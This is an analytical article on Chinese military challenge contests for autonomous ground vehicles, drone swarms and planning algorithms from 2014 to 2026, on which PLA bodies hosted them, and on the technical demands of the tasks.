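# Chinese Military Challenge Contests for Drone Swarms and Unmanned Vehicles, and the Equipment Development Department's Part in Them

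## Who runs these contests, and what is the Equipment Development Department's part?

Since 2014 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, has held open contests for unmanned vehicles, drone swarms and military algorithms. Universities, state arms companies, private firms and military institutes compete in them. The two main series are Crossing Obstacles (跨越险阻), for unmanned ground vehicles, and the Unmanned Contest (无人争锋), which began in 2018 and is for drone swarms.

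The Army has run Crossing Obstacles since 2016, and the Air Force's research academy managed the Unmanned Contest with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company. Writers often credit these contests to the Equipment Development Department, but this is mostly wrong. The department is responsible for weapons development across the whole PLA and answers to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the PLA. Its own contests were of a different kind. One, in 2020, was for algorithms that plan joint operations, and in the other, in June 2026, serving troops flew and repaired small drones.

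### How a challenge contest works

Ordinary military procurement starts from a written requirement. The buyer picks a contractor, pays for the development and tests the product at the end, often years later. In a challenge contest, the buyer instead publishes a task and a scoring rule, and anyone who meets the entry conditions can enter a machine or a program to compete against the others. The best-known example is the 2004 Grand Challenge of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in which 15 vehicles set out from the desert outside Barstow, California, to drive themselves 142 miles to Primm, Nevada (DARPA, 2014). The longer-term aim was to speed up the development of technology for self-driving ground vehicles.

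A contest lets the buyer compare dozens of approaches on one test range under one set of rules, including some from people who would never have bid for a contract. But it measures only a few days' performance on one course. A team can win with a system that factories couldn't mass-produce or soldiers couldn't maintain, so contests can contribute to procurement but can't replace it.

Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, discussed the PLA's likely reasons for holding the contests in *The PLA's AI Competitions* (The Diplomat, 2020). Clay argues that they bring new participants and ideas into a traditional development system, put the PLA in direct contact with younger innovators inside and outside its ranks, and make it look more modern to the technically minded graduates it wants to recruit. An officer who worked on the 2014 ground contest said the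 organisers wanted to check the "battlefield adaptability" of autonomous vehicles and try out new approaches to military innovation.

Some contests can also lead to purchases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed PLA notices from January 2023 to December 2024 and Chinese press reports into 2025. It found a 2025 contest on cooperation between air, surface and underwater craft whose organisers promised the best equipment priority in fast-track purchasing. CSET also lists a flight test of very cheap drones whose winners may enter procurement lists. Organisers are sometimes frank about what the PLA lacks. Those announcing a 2023 contest in defeating drone swarms complained that existing counter-swarm systems had low autonomy, struggled to handle many targets at once and reacted slowly.

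In this field, a swarm is a group of unmanned craft that coordinate with one another to do a task. Fifty drones flown by fifty pilots are not a swarm, even in close formation. An autonomous craft works without human input during the task, rather than under remote control. A single craft can be autonomous without being part of a swarm, and a drone contest need not involve either swarming or autonomy.

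The open invitations stem from military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian research and industry into military development, and vice versa. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, study how the PLA draws on civilian AI, which they consider key to Beijing's plans to outmatch its rivals. Contests are a cheap way to do this because civilian teams bring work they have already done. More than 100 teams entered a 2023 Navy contest for algorithms that recognise electronic and underwater-sound targets, according to CSET. Entrants included Peking University, the state shipbuilding company and the PLA's own National University of Defense Technology.

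### The equipment system before and after 2016

Much of the confusion over who hosts the contests stems from a reorganisation in 2016. Before then, the CMC worked through four general departments, all led by army officers, which together also served as the headquarters of the ground forces. The newest of these, the General Armament Department, was created in 1998 and handled weapons development and procurement. In January 2016, Xi Jinping's military reform abolished the general departments and replaced them with 15 new CMC departments, commissions and offices.

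*Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes how the general departments' responsibilities and units were reassigned. The Equipment Development Department took over research, development, testing and evaluation, procurement management, and building information systems. General Zhang Youxia, the old department's last director, moved to the new one. The Science and Technology Commission, which advises the leadership on weapons development, became a separate CMC body. Most of the general departments' space, cyber and electronic warfare units moved to a new Strategic Support Force, and a new Army headquarters took over oversight of ground forces equipment.

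The Equipment Development Department succeeded the General Armament Department, but the Army took over the job of equipping ground troops, and with it the contest for ground vehicles.

*Chinese Military Reform in the Age of Xi Jinping* describes service headquarters after the reform as moving to an exclusive focus on "organize, train, and equip", while five theatre commands put together forces for operations. The services have their own equipment departments, with research academies to do the technical work, so a service can take a problem to outsiders without needing the Equipment Development Department to do it. The Rocket Force did this with a targeting problem in a 2020 contest called "Intelligent Rocket and Fire Eyes". According to Clay, the Rocket Force's equipment department hosted the contest, with support from the Rocket Force's research academy and from an institute of the state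 missile maker CASIC that works on guidance for solid-fuelled ballistic missiles. Four of the five subject areas concerned image recognition or detection, and the fifth concerned matching images from different sensors.

It is less clear how far the department can steer the services. The defence ministry has spoken of a division of labour in weapons development between the department, the services and the theatres, but Saunders and colleagues could not tell how it would work in practice. Chinese announcements commonly distinguish the host of an event (主办), the body that carries it out (承办) and the bodies that assist (协办). English accounts add to the uncertainty by saying that somebody "ran", "managed", "hosted" or "sponsored" a contest, and a reader can't always tell which of the Chinese roles is meant.

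### Which body hosted which contest

Sources conflict on who ran the 2014 ground-vehicle contest. Clay traces it to the General Armament Department, and the officer who explained its aims worked in that department's Army Equipment Office. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, wrote in 2019 that the Army's Equipment Department ran it. Clay's version fits the dates better, because the Army had no separate headquarters in 2014 to house such a department. Kania may have used the later name for the same people. The Army Equipment Office seems to have been the predecessor of the Army's Equipment Department, though this is an inference from the names and from the transfer of ground equipment in 2016.

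The attribution is firm from 2016 onwards. Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize Unmanned Ground System Challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016* names the Equipment Department of the PLA Army as sponsor of that year's contest. According to Clay, the same department works through the Army's research academy to set the requirements and content of the series.

Clay dates the Army's series from 2016, but the PLA's own numbering seems to start earlier. The official notice for the 2023 contest, listed by CSET, calls it the fifth. That count works if the earlier contests were held in 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021, the year to which the Army had postponed its 2020 event. Without the General Armament Department's 2014 contest, 2023 would be the fourth. So if the 2021 contest went ahead, the Army appears to count the 2014 contest as the first of its own.

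Clay says that the Air Force's research academy and CETC's Academy of Electronic Science manage the Unmanned Contest, which Clay translates as "Unmanned Dominance", with support from the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, Beijing Institute of Technology, Tsinghua University and others. Clay does not name the Equipment Development Department among them. CSET includes later editions under the name "Uncrewed Supremacy" but gives no host for them. CSET also doesn't name the department as a host of PLA contests in general, though it names only a selection of hosts. On this evidence, the Air Force and CETC run the Unmanned Contest. The department may have approved of it or even paid for some of it, but neither Clay nor CSET reports that it did.

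Another Air Force series, the "Intelligent Aerospace" drone challenge, is also easy to confuse with the Unmanned Contest. The Air Force Engineering University hosted it, with about 100 teams in 2018 and 112 in 2019. Its events included air combat between pairs of drones, recognising several targets and avoiding collisions.

Clay's article may have contributed to the misattribution. It opens by describing the contests as led by the PLA's "equipment departments", which is fair, but its conclusion refers to "EDD-led, competition-centric practices", where EDD means the Equipment Development Department. The department hosted only one of the seven series Clay describes, so anyone who reads only the conclusion will get the wrong host for most of the others. Given its responsibilities, the department could set a general policy that the services carry out, which would be a defense of the phrase, but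 Clay doesn't argue this.

The department hosted a drone contest much later, "Fengying 2026", which was the first contest for small drones open to units from the whole PLA. Li Guoli and Xie Ben (2026) reported on its opening for the state news agency Xinhua in *“蜂影2026”全军首届小微无人机创新运用挑战赛开赛*.

| Contest | Year | Host | Source for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground unmanned platform contest | 2014 | General Armament Department | Clay; Kania names the Army Equipment Department |
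| Crossing Obstacles | 2016 | Army Equipment Department | Army Recognition |
| Crossing Obstacles | 2018 | Army Equipment Department, through the Army's research academy | Clay |
| Unmanned Contest | from 2018 | Air Force research academy and CETC | Clay |
| Intelligent Aerospace | 2018, 2019 | Air Force Engineering University | Clay |
| Intelligent Space Cup | 2019 | Equipment department of the Strategic Support Force's space branch, with guidance from the Equipment Development Department | Clay |
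| Intelligent Rocket and Fire Eyes | 2020 | Rocket Force equipment department | Clay |
| Joint operations challenge | 2020 | Equipment Development Department | Clay |
| Navy underwater-vehicle event | planned for 2020 | No host named; notice on the Equipment Development Department's website | Clay |
| All-Domain Support | 2024 | A Joint Logistics Support Force unit and an institute of the Academy of Military Sciences | CSET |
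| Fengying 2026 | 2026 | Equipment Development Department and CMC Training and Administration Department | Li and Xie |

### What the department did itself

The 2020 joint operations challenge is the clearest example before 2026 of the department holding its own contest. Clay reports that the contest's official website listed the department as host, with support from CETC, CASIC and the National University of Defense Technology. A poster for the event listed only one CETC unit, the 28th Research Institute. Contestants wrote algorithms and trained them on a simulation platform the host had built, so they didn't need to bring hardware.

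The scenario was a "joint island strike" to settle a sovereignty dispute over an island that the adversary occupied. Red, the home side in Chinese exercises, had to hit two command posts on the island to paralyse the enemy's command and control. Its algorithm had to plan and make decisions across reconnaissance, electromagnetic countermeasures and coordinated fire. Each side had close to 100 combat units in 15 categories. Clay names eight: early warning aircraft, fighters, bombers, electronic warfare aircraft, ground radars, air defence missiles, anti-ship missiles and destroyers.

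Clay reads the wording as a euphemism for an invasion of Taiwan, and it is hard to think of another island that fits. The contestants' task looks more like the opening strikes of such a campaign than a full invasion, because none of the eight categories is a landing ship and the objective is a pair of headquarters. Clay's account doesn't include winners or scores, so it doesn't show how well any of the algorithms did.

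The series seems to have continued. CSET's list of contests reported in the Chinese press in 2023–2025 includes a joint operations wargaming challenge called "Strategy within Inches – Joint Intelligence Victory", a name very close to that of the 2020 contest ("Stratagem at Heart, Jointness to Win" in Clay's translation). The later contest's stated purpose was to support research on next-generation planning systems. CSET doesn't say who hosted it.

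The department, rather than a single service, may have taken on this contest because the simulated force mixed aircraft, ships and ground-based missiles. The problem therefore belonged to no single service, while the department's remit covers all of them. Fengying 2026 was also open to the whole PLA. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and there is at least one exception. The 2024 "All-Domain Support" contest, on unmanned systems for logistics, also spanned all domains, but CSET names the Joint Logistics Support Force and the Academy of Military Sciences as its hosts.

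The equipment department of the Strategic Support Force's space branch, rather than the Equipment Development Department, hosted the "Intelligent Space Cup" (天智杯), which dates from 2018. Clay says the Equipment Development Department gave the contest "direct guidance", and explains the link by noting that most of the known units in the space branch had belonged to the General Armament Department before 2016, as had key parts of the Equipment Development Department. Clay doesn't say whether the guidance consisted of money, choice of topics or just a name on the notice.

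The cup was about data, not vehicles. The 2019 competition lasted around six months and had one track for detecting and recognising objects in satellite imagery and another for processing geographic, weather and hydrological data. For the second competition, due in late 2020, the organisers kept the weather and hydrological data and added tasks in interpreting remote sensing data and processing data for situational awareness. Clay thought the pandemic might have delayed it.

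The department had an even smaller part in the Navy's underwater-vehicle event. In May 2020 its procurement website, WEAIN, carried a notice for a first "exchange event" on unmanned underwater vehicles. The organisers planned a contest for vehicles of under one ton, an exhibition and a conference, to be held that September in Kunming, an inland city in the south-west. Clay treats the event as a Navy programme, and the notice doesn't contradict this, since procurement sites routinely carry other organisations' notices. In November 2020, two months after the planned date, Clay was still waiting for further details.

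Fengying 2026, whose name means roughly "bee shadow", opened in Shijiazhuang, Hebei province, on 24 June 2026 and was to last three days. According to Li and Xie's report, the Equipment Development Department and the CMC's Training and Administration Department hosted it, the Army's headquarters staff assisted, and the Army Engineering University carried it out. An account in English could therefore say that the university or the Army "ran" the contest and be partly right.

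All 69 teams came from PLA units. They competed in assembling and adjusting drones, repairing them under battlefield conditions, piloting them tactically and using them together. The organisers grouped the skills under four verbs: "fly" for basic piloting, "modify" for technical improvements, "link" for networked use, and "manage" for upkeep and support. Each event tested some of these skills. A timed event in assembling, adjusting and delivering drones mainly tested soldiers' knowledge of their equipment and their ability to modify it. A low-altitude obstacle course required precise piloting and quick maintenance. The organisers also held repair demonstrations and displayed units' own innovations.

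Fengying tested users, whereas Crossing Obstacles and the Unmanned Contest tested developers. A university team that enters the Unmanned Contest wants to show that its coordination software works. A team at Fengying had to show that it could get a drone into the air, through a course and back into service after damage. Precise piloting is also close to the opposite of autonomy. The "link" events may have included some swarming, but Li and Xie describe none. The training department co-hosted the contest, which fits the focus on users, since Saunders and colleagues say the department oversees training and military education.

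Contests for users existed before 2026. CSET had already listed an equipment challenge called "Contest of the Uncrewed" that served to train non-commissioned officers, and it names the training department among the hosts of earlier contests. According to Xinhua, the 2026 event was new in its scale, as the first competition to bring together small-drone teams from across the PLA. The organisers also hoped the event would aid equipment development. They described it as a testing ground for equipment and tactics, and said it should tackle problems of combat use "from the equipment side". That would explain why a department for weapons development took an interest in how well soldiers fly drones.

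Li and Xie filed their report on the opening day, so it has no rankings or times. They don't name the drones either, and it is unclear whether these were standard-issue, commercial or built by the teams.

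## What did the ground-vehicle contests test, and who did well?

In the Crossing Obstacles contests, uncrewed vehicles must cross rough country and carry out a military task on the way. Reports of the series give entry numbers for 2016 and 2018 and name two of the five winners from 2016. None gives completion rates, scores or how often people had to take over, so it is hard to judge how well the vehicles drove.

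### Why off-road driving is harder

A self-driving vehicle has to sense its surroundings, plan a route, and steer, accelerate and brake to follow it, all of which are harder off-road. Chen Huiyan and Zhang Yu, of Beijing Institute of Technology, surveyed methods for these tasks in *An overview of research on military unmanned ground vehicles* (2014), published in the year of the first contest.

On a city street, the sensors mainly have to pick out the road, traffic signals, pedestrians and other vehicles. In open country, they have to distinguish plants that the vehicle can drive through from rocks and trees that it can't, and find "negative obstacles" such as ditches and cliffs, which are easy to miss because nothing sticks up. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, is good at locating obstacles, while cameras are better at recognising types of ground. Chen and Zhang say that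 no single sensor can do everything, so designers combine several. Using several also helps when dust, fog or rain causes one to fail.

The vehicle must also determine its position. Dense woods and canyons can block satellite navigation. Inertial sensors, which track acceleration and turning, can fill in briefly, but their errors keep growing. Counting wheel turns works well on flat streets but badly on rough ground, where wheels slip. Software can also track visual features from one camera frame to the next. Chen and Zhang put the error of this method at 0.1% to 2% of the distance travelled, and a 2% error would leave a vehicle 200 metres off after ten kilometres. Software can also build a map while locating the vehicle in it, then correct the accumulated error when the vehicle returns to a place already mapped.

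Planning a vehicle's whole route in detail takes too much computing and requires a complete map, but a vehicle that plans only from what is nearby can drive into a dead end. Many designs therefore use one program to choose a general path and another to find a smooth, collision-free line that the vehicle can physically follow. The planning has to be fast because military vehicles mostly travel at 10 to 60 km/h, compared with 10 km/h or less for most mobile robots.

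Mobility is the chassis's ability to get over the ground, which depends on things like suspension, grip, power and ground clearance. A person with a remote control can replace the perception and planning software, but can't make up for a chassis that gets stuck. Finishing a course therefore demonstrates a vehicle's mobility, but not necessarily its autonomy.

### The first contests, in 2014 and 2016

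Little is public about the 2014 contest. According to the officer whom Clay quotes in The Diplomat, the organisers wanted to test vehicles' fitness for the battlefield, test new routes to innovation, and speed up the development of autonomous technology. Clay doesn't describe the course or name any entrants or winners.

Popular Science's *Chinese Autonomous Tanks*, published in October 2014, has pictures of Chinese military vehicles fitted with self-driving sensors. Some may have been entrants, though the article doesn't mention a contest. One was a 1960s-type tracked personnel carrier with three groups of sensors around its crew hatches. Others included a four-wheel-drive reconnaissance vehicle and the chassis of an airborne fighting vehicle. Similar vehicles reached the final in 2016, so the same research teams may have built the ones pictured.

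The 2016 contest is the best documented. Army Recognition reports that 73 teams from 44 universities, institutes and companies entered the preliminary round, held from 6 to 13 September at Tahe in Heilongjiang province. Twenty-two teams reached the final in Beijing, which ended on 18 October. The aim was to explore robotic technologies that might suit PLA service, according to Shephard Media's *China explores military UGV designs*.

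The final had three tasks: carrying out missions on open ground, searching and scouting an urban battlefield, and transporting loads through mountains. Army Recognition doesn't give the rules, but the settings suggest what each task required. On open ground, a vehicle has to find passable terrain far enough ahead to keep up its speed. In a built-up area, walls block its view and satellite signals, and the vehicle has to avoid collisions and recognise what it was sent to find. Mountain transport puts the most strain on the chassis, because a heavy load on a slope makes slipping and tipping more likely. The planning software also has to reject routes the vehicle could manage when empty.

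The organisers divided the vehicles into five groups by platform, weight, function and structure. *An Autonomous Robot Contest* (2016), another Popular Science article, names some of the finalists in each.

| Group | Type | Finalists named |
|---|---|---|
| A | Highly autonomous cars | Teli, a converted Toyota Land Cruiser (Beijing Institute of Technology); SMART 1, a tracked vehicle (Military Transportation University) |
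| B | All-terrain autonomous vehicles | Desert Wolf, a converted 4×4 reconnaissance vehicle (National University of Defense Technology); another 4×4 conversion (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| C | Small tracked robots for urban scouting and bomb disposal | Beijing Motors and Qingdao Hi Tech Corporation, two of five finalists |
| D | Legged robots | Two "Da Gou" four-legged robots (Shandong University and the state arms maker Norinco); Iron Horse (Beijing Jiaotong University) |
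| E | Cargo vehicles | A 6×6 with independently moving wheels (the PLA's armoured engineering academy); North Spirit, another 6×6 (a Beijing mechanical research institute); two coupled four-wheeled vehicles (Sunward) |

The legged group included two different designs. A four-legged robot like Da Gou can place each foot separately, but its software has to keep it balanced. Iron Horse used Klann linkages, sets of hinged bars that turn a crank's rotation into a walking step. Popular Science credits this design with greater stability and simplicity, but a linkage repeats much the same step whatever the ground is like, so the robot can't choose its footholds.

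Sunward's coupled vehicles could link up as a convoy and follow a chosen person or vehicle. This is useful for carrying supplies and easier than navigating alone, because the leader has already found a route.

Five teams won their groups, but Army Recognition names only two of their organisations, the PLA's Military Transportation University and Sunward Equipment Group, and doesn't say which groups they won. Judging from the list of finalists, the university seems to have won the autonomous car group and Sunward the cargo vehicle group, unless either had another vehicle in the final.

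The university's win was not very surprising, because in 2015 it had beaten a field of about 20 teams in China's civilian Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge. That was its second win in a row with a Velodyne lidar, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Velodyne 3D LiDAR Sensors Used to Win Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge* (2015). In this case, the Army's contest confirmed the strength of a PLA team rather than identifying a strong team from outside the military.

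Sunward is closer to the kind of company that an open contest should attract. In 2018 it unveiled an eight-wheeled unmanned vehicle for carrying troops and cargo, which can cross a 1.2-metre vertical obstacle, according to Army Recognition's *AirShow China 2018* (2018). This shows that Sunward stayed in the business, but the article doesn't connect the vehicle to the contest or mention any PLA order. It also makes claims only about the vehicle's mobility, not its autonomy.

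### Growth in 2018

The 2018 contest ran from 12 to 23 September in Changping, a district of Beijing. China's defence ministry counted 136 teams under 61 lead organisations, according to *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018). The lead organisations were 26 private firms, 14 military and political colleges, 11 research institutes and 10 state firms. The teams competed in four categories, divided into ten groups.

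The number of teams had risen by 86% since 2016, but the number of organisations by only 39%, from 44 to 61. So roughly half of the growth in teams came from organisations entering more teams each, about 2.2 on average compared with 1.7 in 2016. This comparison is rough because a "lead" organisation may have had partners that the ministry didn't count, and because the 2016 figures are for a preliminary round, which the 2018 report doesn't mention.

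Private firms made up 43% of the lead organisations, more than any other type, which is good evidence that the contest drew entrants from outside the traditional arms industry. Their share of the teams may have been different, and the figures come without a list of 2018 winners, so they don't show whether private firms built the best vehicles.

Entry numbers also don't measure how much work went into each machine. In the first final of a separate national contest for students, many teams had bought commercial products and made only simple changes, one expert told the PLA's newspaper for its report on the second contest (Lü Xiaobo, Wang Xiaokang and Zhang Xin, 2026, *“智”汇青春 “志”铸国防*). The organisers then changed the rules so that teams without their own technology would struggle even to finish. Nothing suggests that Crossing Obstacles had the same problem.

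The 2018 tasks were more ambitious than those in 2016. The organisers wanted to see how vehicles crossed very difficult terrain while doing other work. Clay lists autonomous movement, reconnaissance, animal-like robots, and mountain missions that included transport, strikes and penetrating enemy positions. Another event tested "air and ground coordinated blockade and control". A drone can see over a ridge that blocks a ground vehicle's sensors, but this helps only if the two can match what their sensors detect to the same map. An error in either one's position could send the ground vehicle to the wrong place.

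The contest took place at a test site of the Army research academy's armoured forces institute. The Army often follows it with a high-level meeting on the same subjects, where military units, universities and companies share information. The meeting may help a firm that wants to sell to the Army as much as a good contest result would.

### Swarms, concepts and algorithms, 2021 to 2023

The programme for the postponed 2021 contest was to include a "recon-strike" event for swarms of ground vehicles and drones, and another for animal-like robots that fight alongside soldiers. A recon-strike swarm has to establish a shared list of real targets, assign craft to attack each one, and reassign the work if it loses a member. Clay described these events in advance, and no results from them are public.

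The fifth contest, in 2023, consisted of a "comprehensive scenario" competition, one for new concepts and one for algorithms. According to the notice listed by CSET, its purpose was to advance both the technology and its use in operations. Judging by their names, the concept and algorithm competitions didn't require a vehicle, which would have let in teams that couldn't afford to build one. Testing algorithms on the same data is also fairer than sending vehicles over a course, because the weather and the ground change between runs. But such a test leaves out wheel slip, dust and broken parts, which cause much of the difficulty of driving off-road.

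The 2023 Crossing Obstacles contest is the latest with a confirmed date. There may have been a later one, because CSET's list of contests in the Chinese press, which extends into 2025, includes Crossing Obstacles without giving a year. The Army remained interested in the subject. Another notice in CSET's collection describes an Army unit's challenge in detecting targets over a wide area, combining information into a single picture and crossing complex terrain. The 2025 contest on cooperation between different kinds of craft had one event in which several ground vehicles shared transport work in a city, and another in which drones had to follow moving ground vehicles and land on them.

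### Did the vehicles drive themselves?

The organisers clearly wanted autonomy, and many entrants built for it. A 2014 Popular Science article reasoned that the simplest remote-controlled vehicles carry only video cameras, so the lidar and radar on the Chinese vehicles suggested self-driving. It also noted that China already had remote-controlled mine-clearing robots and would gain little by putting the same technology into so many armoured vehicles. This is a fair inference about what the builders intended, but the sensors can't show whether a vehicle was driving itself during a particular run.

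Yu Zhou's *Unmanned Ground Systems Challenge* gives a first-hand account of working on mapping and navigation for a team from the State Key Laboratory of Robotics in October 2016. The team combined data from three types of lidar, with 1, 32 and 64 laser beams. Its software found the plane of the road using RANSAC, a method that fits a surface to measurements while ignoring those that don't belong. It then turned the data into a grid map and traced the road's route on it.

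Zhou combined camera tracking with inertial sensors to keep track of the vehicle without GPS, and also tried estimating its movement from lidar. Zhou says this was to "meet the requirements", which suggests that the organisers expected vehicles to cope with losing GPS. An operator watching a video feed would have had little use for most of this software, so at least one team was seriously attempting autonomy. However, the team filled in some of the lidar data by hand, and Zhou doesn't say how the vehicle performed in the contest.

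Contests for unmanned vehicles can also allow human drivers. Lü and colleagues reported that at the student contest's second final, in September 2026, a competitor used a joystick to control a ground vehicle that attacked targets found by a teammate's drone. The organisers had given autonomy more weight that year and required some of it in the ground counter-drone and unmanned boat events, according to China Youth Daily's *AI赛场淬炼青年志* (2026). If organisers still had to push teams away from manual control in 2026, Crossing Obstacles may well have allowed some of it ten years earlier.

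Figures for how many vehicles finished, how far they drove and how often a person stepped in would settle the matter, but none are public for any Crossing Obstacles vehicle. Other projects have published such figures. Five vehicles completed DARPA's 2005 desert race, according to *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Chen and Zhang report that Crusher, an American research vehicle, had driven itself more than 250 km over rocks, ditches, steep slopes and brush by 2007.

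Even separate rankings for each task would help, as a civilian contest for four-legged robots in Beijing showed in November 2026. Beijing Daily's *负重越障、废墟搜救，四足机器人在北京中关村“过招”* (2026) lists the top three teams in carrying loads over rough terrain and in emergency search and rescue. Xuanji Dynamics won the first event and Arise Lab won the second, but neither made the top three in the other event. The overall champion, DEEP Robotics, won neither. Crossing Obstacles named only one champion per group, so a team could have won mainly because it had the best chassis.

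## What did the drone swarm contest demand, and what came of it?

The first Unmanned Contest banned satellite navigation and any human intervention in a drone's flight between take-off and landing, according to Ma Jun's preview for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行* (2018).

CETC announced the contest on 14 May 2018 and planned to hold it in June. Dozens of teams had already signed up. The stated aim was to explore how autonomous swarms might fight. Ma contrasted the contest drones with consumer drones that follow a preset program to form pictures in the sky. The contest drones had to sense their surroundings, recognise targets and avoid one another.

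### Finding a position without satellites

Without satellite navigation, a drone's position estimate drifts as its inertial sensors' errors build up, as happens in a ground vehicle. For example, an accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high puts the estimate off by ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds, or 18 metres after one minute. Cameras or lidar can correct this, as they can on the ground. But a drone has no wheel turns to count, wind pushes it sideways, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop while its software works out its position.

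In a swarm, the position errors of different drones also combine. If two drones each have a typical error of 2 metres along the line between them, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 metres. That is more than half of a 5-metre gap. Drones can avoid this problem by measuring the distance to their neighbours directly, with cameras or radio signals. A formation can then hold together even if every drone's estimate of its map position is wrong. But the drones still need a shared frame of reference when one has to send another the location of a target.

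Ma mentions no ban on radio links between drones, so the 2018 teams' drones could probably still exchange positions and plans. The teams also knew in advance that they would have no satellite positioning, whereas an enemy can start jamming in mid-flight and might block the radio links as well. In 2024, CETC's 29th Research Institute used *拒止环境下微型无人机集群搜索研究* to set university students the harder problem of searching an area with a swarm of tiny drones that might lose both satellite positioning and communications. *无人机集群的干扰管理* (2025), a review of interference in drone swarms, also lists changes in weather and terrain as threats to reliability, along with sensing errors, including conflicts between data from different kinds of sensor.

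### The three planned tests

The first test was a race in formation through four gates, placed at random along the route. Teams scored more for finishing with more drones, flying closer together and flying faster. Each of these makes collisions more likely, so teams had to decide how much risk to take. Ma doesn't say how the organisers weighted the three criteria, so it is unclear whether ten drones in a loose formation could beat five in a tight one.

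Drones flying 5 metres apart at 20 metres per second keep their spacing while their speeds match, but they have little time to react when the formation narrows or turns for a gate and their speeds briefly differ. If one drone slows by 4 metres per second and the one behind doesn't react, they collide after 1.25 seconds. A position report that arrives a tenth of a second late is also about 2 metres out of date. Software can compensate by predicting where the neighbours will be, but dodging one neighbour may put a drone in the path of another.

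For the second test, a cooperative search and attack, the drones had to search a set area, tell real targets from decoys, locate the real ones and hit them. They lost points for hitting a decoy. If a hit on a real target gains G points and a hit on a decoy loses L, an attack gains points on average only if the probability that the target is real is above L/(G + L). This threshold is one half if G and L are equal, and two thirds if L is twice G. These values are illustrative, as Ma doesn't give the real ones. A swarm can send a second drone to look at a doubtful target from another angle, but that drone then has less time to search for new targets.

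The swarm also has to divide the targets among its members. If every drone attacks the nearest target, several may choose the same one and leave others alone. A central computer can compare all the possible pairings, but the swarm then depends on that computer and the link to it. In distributed methods, the drones divide the targets among themselves, for example by exchanging bids for each one. *2018年无人机领域热点评述* (Duan Haibin, Shen Yankai and colleagues, 2019), a review of the year's developments in drones, describes a method of allocating tasks modelled on the behaviour of wolf packs. Duan's group at Beihang University tested the method in flight in May 2018.

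The third planned test was autonomous recovery and aerial refuelling, in which the drones had to link up one after another with a lead drone. This requires measuring each drone's position relative to the leader to within the tolerance of the docking mechanism. Its position on the map hardly matters. An error of half a metre might be harmless in the race but could ruin a docking attempt. The drone also has to match the leader's speed closely while flying through the disturbed air behind it. Ma refers to "pre-docking" technology, which suggests that the teams had to position their drones and simulate a connection, without transferring any fuel.

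### What happened in June 2018

The contest took place at CETC's industrial park in Laishui county, Hebei province. Duan and colleagues name the Air Force as its host. It drew 448 participants in 50 teams, and the winners included teams from the Air Force Engineering University and Harbin Engineering University, a civilian school.

Ma's preview listed docking as the third test, but Kania's later account lists "autonomous confrontation" instead. Confrontation would have been a very different problem, because an opposing swarm, unlike a gate or a decoy, reacts to what a team does. It was feasible by then, as teams from three US military academies had ended a contest with an aerial swarm battle in April 2017 (DARPA, 2017).

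Duan and colleagues, who wrote their review after the contest, list precise positioning and pre-docking in the air among the technologies it assessed, and they don't mention confrontation. Docking was therefore probably on the final programme. But they may have taken the list from an announcement, and they say only that there were several events, so the organisers could have added confrontation or, at a late stage, replaced docking with it.

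Neither Duan and colleagues nor Clay gives scores or describes failures, so it is unclear how many drones got through the gates, how many decoys the teams hit, or whether any drone docked. A team could have won with a modest performance if the others did worse.

Chinese researchers were already flying drone swarms before the contest. In January 2018, more than 20 drones from the National University of Defense Technology took off in succession, gathered in formation and flew to a set area for reconnaissance. Duan and colleagues say the flight tested a form of supervised control with very few people per drone. The contest was stricter because it banned any human input, but a team that came to Laishui with a working swarm may have owed little of it to the contest.

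### The second and third contests

The second contest took place in Xi'an, the capital of Shaanxi province. Clay doesn't give its date, tasks or winners, but describes it as already over in November 2020, so it took place between the summer of 2018 and then.

More is known about the third contest because a participant, Liu, described it on a project page, *The Third "Unmanned Vanguard" Intelligent Swarm System Challenge*. Each team sent three to five rotary-wing drones to search an area for targets. The drones could fly in formation and approach from any direction. They sent each target's position to fixed-wing drones waiting in the air, which dropped simulated munitions on it. Teams scored more for locating and hitting targets accurately and for finishing quickly.

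This division of labour makes sense because a rotary-wing drone can hover over a doubtful target, while a fixed-wing drone generally flies faster and farther on the same energy but has to keep moving. However, splitting the work lets errors accumulate. The searching drone's estimates of its own position and camera direction may be wrong, and the attacking drone adds errors in its own position and in when it releases the munition.

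For example, a pointing error of one degree shifts the estimated position of a target 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres. Without air resistance, a munition released from a height of 50 metres at 20 metres per second would fall for 3.2 seconds and land 64 metres ahead of the release point. Releasing it a tenth of a second late would move the impact another 2 metres. With satellite navigation, the two drones would at least share a map. Liu doesn't say whether the 2018 ban still applied or whether the organisers still prohibited human input.

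Liu's team built a distributed system with separate software modules for planning movement, making joint decisions and detecting objects. The team demonstrated it in simulation, then put the algorithms on real drones. This is evidence that at least one team progressed to flying hardware, but Liu doesn't report how the team did in the contest.

The three to five searching drones were a small swarm compared with the 200 fixed-wing drones CETC had flown together by May 2018. It was difficult to get two kinds of aircraft to cooperate and to complete the whole sequence from search to attack. The 2018 search and attack test had already covered much of this, though Ma doesn't mention any requirement to use different types of drone.

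The date of the third contest is also unconfirmed, but it was probably after November 2020, since Clay mentions only two contests. The "Uncrewed Supremacy" challenge on CSET's list is probably a later edition of the series, and could be the third contest or a fourth. The challenge's stated aims were to explore new ways of operating and to speed up the move from the laboratory to the battlefield.

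### The 2023 contests in defeating swarms

Contests in stopping drones also began in 2018, the same year as the Unmanned Contest. That September, the CMC's Science and Technology Commission hosted a counter-drone challenge called "Invisible Interception 2018" (无形截击), according to Duan and colleagues. Two contests in 2023 dealt specifically with swarms.

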